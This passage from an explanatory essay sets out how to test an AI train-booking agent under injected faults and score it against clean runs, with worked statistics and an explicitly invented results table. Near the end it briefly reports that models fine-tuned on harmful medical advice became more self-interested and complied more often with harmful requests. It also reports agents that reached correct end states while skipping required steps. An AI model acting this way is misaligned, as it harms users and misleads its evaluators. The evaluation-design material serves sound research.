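The page has to open before payment because an agent can't use evidence it hasn't seen. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a false tool result and evidence against that result appeared at some point. Only 17 of these runs showed the evidence before the agent first used the affected information. A planner that didn't compare the times would also book the 8:00, so booking it would count against the planner's error detection rather than its goal.

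In the test with a failing booking tool, the tool books the 8:00, but the reply gets lost and the system receives a time-out message. The feedback rule and the store each resubmit the booking, leaving the traveller with two tickets. The planner lists the existing bookings, finds the ticket and stops. The script also ends with one ticket, because it never looks at the reply, so only the planner's check distinguishes it from the script.

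The booking software could hide these differences by rejecting duplicates. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed recorded model responses through different versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. When a reply was lost or delayed, a simple version repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials and a version with full safeguards never did. Both versions received the same model responses, so the difference came from the software. In the train test, the experimenter should switch off duplicate protection, or the agent may get credit for the booking software's design.

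**Cancelled line.** The tool rejects the 8:00 with a message that the Coast line is closed all day. The script stops, and the feedback rule keeps requesting the 8:00. The store tries the 8:30, which is also on the Coast line, and then books the 8:45, which arrives too late. The planner rules out both Coast trains, skips the 8:45 and books the express. This change separates all four systems. (If the Valley line were closed too, the right response would be to stop and tell the traveller.)

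**Edited memory.** The agent's notes record that the traveller can reach the station at 7:40. The experimenter checks that the agent has no other copy of this time, then changes it to 8:20. The planner then books the 8:30. The script and the feedback rule don't read the notes, and the store has no response for this change. Like the robot that kept only a value for each corridor, the store keeps an answer but not the facts it depends on.

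The matching sham is an equally small edit to a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the number of bags. Xiao and Yu's experiment shows why this control is needed. They gave agents a fabricated record of either a failed search or neutral work of the same length. In one model, Qwen3-Next, the neutral record alone lowered the rate of switching to a productive search strategy by 13 points, and the failed search lowered it by another 63.5 points. In the eight other models they tested this way, the neutral record had no effect.

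**Reordered columns.** None of the four systems should respond to a change in column order, but real models often do. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) asked seven models to classify rows of data. Shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15% to 23% of their decisions. Repeating an identical request changed only 2% to 9% of decisions in the open-weight models. Overall scores often barely moved, because reordering corrected some decisions and made others wrong. The experimenter should therefore compare which train the agent books, as well as how often it succeeds, and use repeated clean runs as the baseline.

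As with the heating timer, the experimenter should also test the three simplest systems. If the fixed script gets credit for re-planning, the scoring is wrong.

### Five measurements

To keep everything else fixed, the experimenter can use the method in *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026). The software records every tool response in a clean run, then replays the run with one response changed. Once the agent departs from the original run, its new calls go to the real tools.

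**Detection** means the agent mentions the problem, or makes a relevant check more often than in clean runs. If a language model judges the agent's remarks, people should label a sample too. In *AgentCheck*, the judge agreed with each of two human labelers about failure detection roughly as well as the labelers agreed with each other (kappas of 0.78 and 0.72, against 0.75).

**Change of course** means requesting a different train or, after the time-out, looking up the booking instead of resubmitting it. Requesting a new seat on the same train doesn't count.

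**Recovery** means ending with exactly one ticket, for a train the traveller can catch and that arrives before the deadline. Any suitable train counts, since the agent may choose a different one on another run. The experimenter should score separately whether the agent took the required steps. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) found that in 318 of 1,879 runs the agent left the files and issues in the correct state but failed the full requirements, usually because it had skipped reading something.

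**Repetition** needs two counts, one for identical requests and one for consecutive calls to the same tool. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials with a given fault, but made three identical calls in fewer than 2%, so most agents that kept calling the same tool were varying their requests.

**Extra calls** are the number of tool calls in a run minus the average number in clean runs of the same task. If clean runs average six calls, a run with nine has three extra calls. An agent that gives up immediately also scores low, so this measure means little without the recovery rate.

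### Comparing with clean runs

Suppose the agent reaches the reference result (one valid ticket) in 80 of 100 clean runs and in 60 of 100 runs with the cancelled line. Without the clean runs, the experimenter might blame the cancellation for all 40 failures, although the agent fails a fifth of the time when nothing is wrong. A single clean run would hardly help, because the cancellation would seem to lower the success rate by 40 percentage points if that run succeeded and to raise it if that run failed. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, two clean runs often disagreed, and relying on one would have made three faults look harmful even though their effects were within ordinary variation.

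The best estimate of the loss is 80 − 60 = 20 points. Its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if the experimenter repeated the whole experiment, is

√(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100) = √0.004 ≈ 0.063,

or 6.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 8 to 32 points. With only ten clean runs, eight of them successful, it would run from about −7 to 47. The experimenter then couldn't rule out that the cancellation had no effect.

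In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Here the experimenter could compare the first 50 clean runs with the last 50. A large difference would suggest that something else had changed, such as the speed of the booking site.

Kaplan also wants researchers who find no change to state how large a change they could have missed. If the agent succeeds in 77 of 100 runs with reordered columns, the loss is 3 percentage points, with an interval from about −8 to 14. The new layout may have made no difference, or it may have lowered success by 10 points.

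### Repeated tasks

These intervals assume that all the runs are independent. Suppose instead that the 100 clean runs came from ten booking tasks with ten runs each, and the 100 runs with a cancelled line came from ten other tasks. Runs of an easy task tend to succeed together and runs of a hard one to fail together, so the tenth run of a task adds less information than the first run of a new one. The usual correction multiplies the variance by

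1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that may need several steps and tools. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.3, the variance is 3.7 times as large, and 100 runs are worth about 27 independent ones. The interval for the 20-point loss widens to about −4 to 44.

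The experimenter can recover some precision by using the same ten tasks in both conditions. Each task then gives one difference in success rate, and much of the variation in difficulty cancels out because a hard task lowers both rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing for comparing two models on the same questions. If the ten differences average 20 points with a standard deviation of 25, the standard error is 25/√10 ≈ 7.9 points. With so few tasks, the multiplier for a 95% interval rises from 1.96 to about 2.26, so the interval runs from about 2 to 38 points.

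For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks usually reduces the standard error more than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example of 400 runs in which the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% smaller than running ten tasks 40 times each. A few repeats are still necessary to show how much the agent's results vary on a single task.

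Six changes and five measurements give up to 30 comparisons. If none of the changes had an effect, one or two comparisons would probably still reach the usual 5% threshold by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose one main measurement for each change in advance. Xu specified 44 comparisons before running the faults, and reported the incomplete ones too.

The experimenter also needs a rule for counting runs that crash. If four of the 100 runs with the cancelled line crashed and 60 of the other 96 succeeded, the experimenter could follow Gupta and calculate the loss twice, counting all four crashes first as failures and then as successes. The loss would be 20 points in the first case and 16 in the second.

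### The signatures in *A Matter of Time*

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) propose a broader set of measurements, mainly for living things. They want researchers to register the details in advance, compare the results with null models, and report the uncertainty. The train test follows the same rules. Its table of predictions is on record before the first run, the three simplest systems serve as null models, and each difference is reported with an interval. López-Díaz and Gershenson also want to know whether a result depends on how the researcher divides up the system. For the train agent, that could mean analysing the language model alone and then together with its notes and tools.

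Their measure of anticipation is the closest to the edited-memory test. It is a pair of numbers:

(*G*<sub>pred</sub>, *G*<sub>int</sub>).

The first measure is how much a system's internal state improves predictions of its future viability, meaning its ability to keep itself going. The second is how much disrupting that state harms the actions that support viability, after allowing for general damage. A booking agent has no viability, so a valid ticket has to stand in for it. If adding the agent's notes to a statistical model that predicts whether it will get a valid ticket cuts the model's error from 0.60 to 0.45, the first measure is 0.15. If the agent gets a valid ticket in 50% of runs after the experimenter scrambles the notes, and in 78% after a sham edit, the second is 28 percentage points.

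López-Díaz and Gershenson require both numbers to be high. Notes that predicted the result without affecting it would be like the thermostat's lamp, and notes that only affected it might just be part of an ordinary feedback loop.

Another signature, the semantic closure index, would give a very different verdict on the agent. It applies to a system's "interpreters", the parts that connect signals to their consequences, and measures the share that the system itself produces or maintains:

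index = Σ *W*(*i*) · internal(*i*) · functional(*i*) / Σ *W*(*i*).

*W*(*i*) is the importance of interpreter *i*. One of the other two terms is 1 if the system maintains the interpreter, and the other is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Each is otherwise 0. The agent's developers built and maintain the software that reads the timetable and makes bookings. If the agent has no other interpreters, its index is 0 even if it matches the planner on every change.

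The other four signatures cover how closely sensing and acting depend on each other, whether the system creates new possibilities for action, whether it keeps producing novelty, and how efficiently it learns while staying viable. López-Díaz and Gershenson, who call their programme preliminary, don't consider any single signature enough. They associate agency with closure, anticipation and the link between sensing and acting occurring together. The train agent would fail that standard because it lacks closure, much as it would fail for those who consider self-maintenance essential to agency.

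### The agent's profile

After 100 runs of each kind, the agent's invented results might look like this:

| Change | Detected a problem | Changed course | Right result | Identical repeats per run | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 6% | 80% | 0.1 | 0 |
| New deadline | n/a | 90% | 78% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| False arrival time | 36% | 33% | 30% | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Time-out after booking | 95% | 60% | 56% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
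| Cancelled line | 97% | 85% | 60% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Edited note | n/a | 84% | 76% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Reordered columns | 9% | 8% | 77% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the deadline changes or the note is edited, the correct result is a train that fits the new information. Even if all the runs were independent, each percentage could be off by up to about 10 points.

The agent behaves most like the planner when its deadline or its notes change. When the line closes, it nearly always notices and usually tries another train, but it doesn't always find the right one. It seldom notices the false arrival time, so after that change it mostly behaves like the three simpler systems.

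The agent's right results average 60% over the five real changes. An agent that scored 60% on each change would have the same average, but it would cope with a false timetable twice as often and adapt to a new deadline less often. Either agent could rank higher depending on how those two changes are weighted, and the experiment gives no basis for choosing the weights. Repeats and extra calls are in different units from the percentages, so including them in a single score would require more arbitrary choices.

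A single score can also hide a change that affects only some kinds of behaviour. Kaplan trained models on harmful medical advice and found that they became more self-interested and complied more often with harmful requests. An overall score would have missed this. López-Díaz and Gershenson also reject a single agency score. The traveller would know from the profile that the agent can usually handle a change in the meeting time, but that someone else should check when the train arrives.
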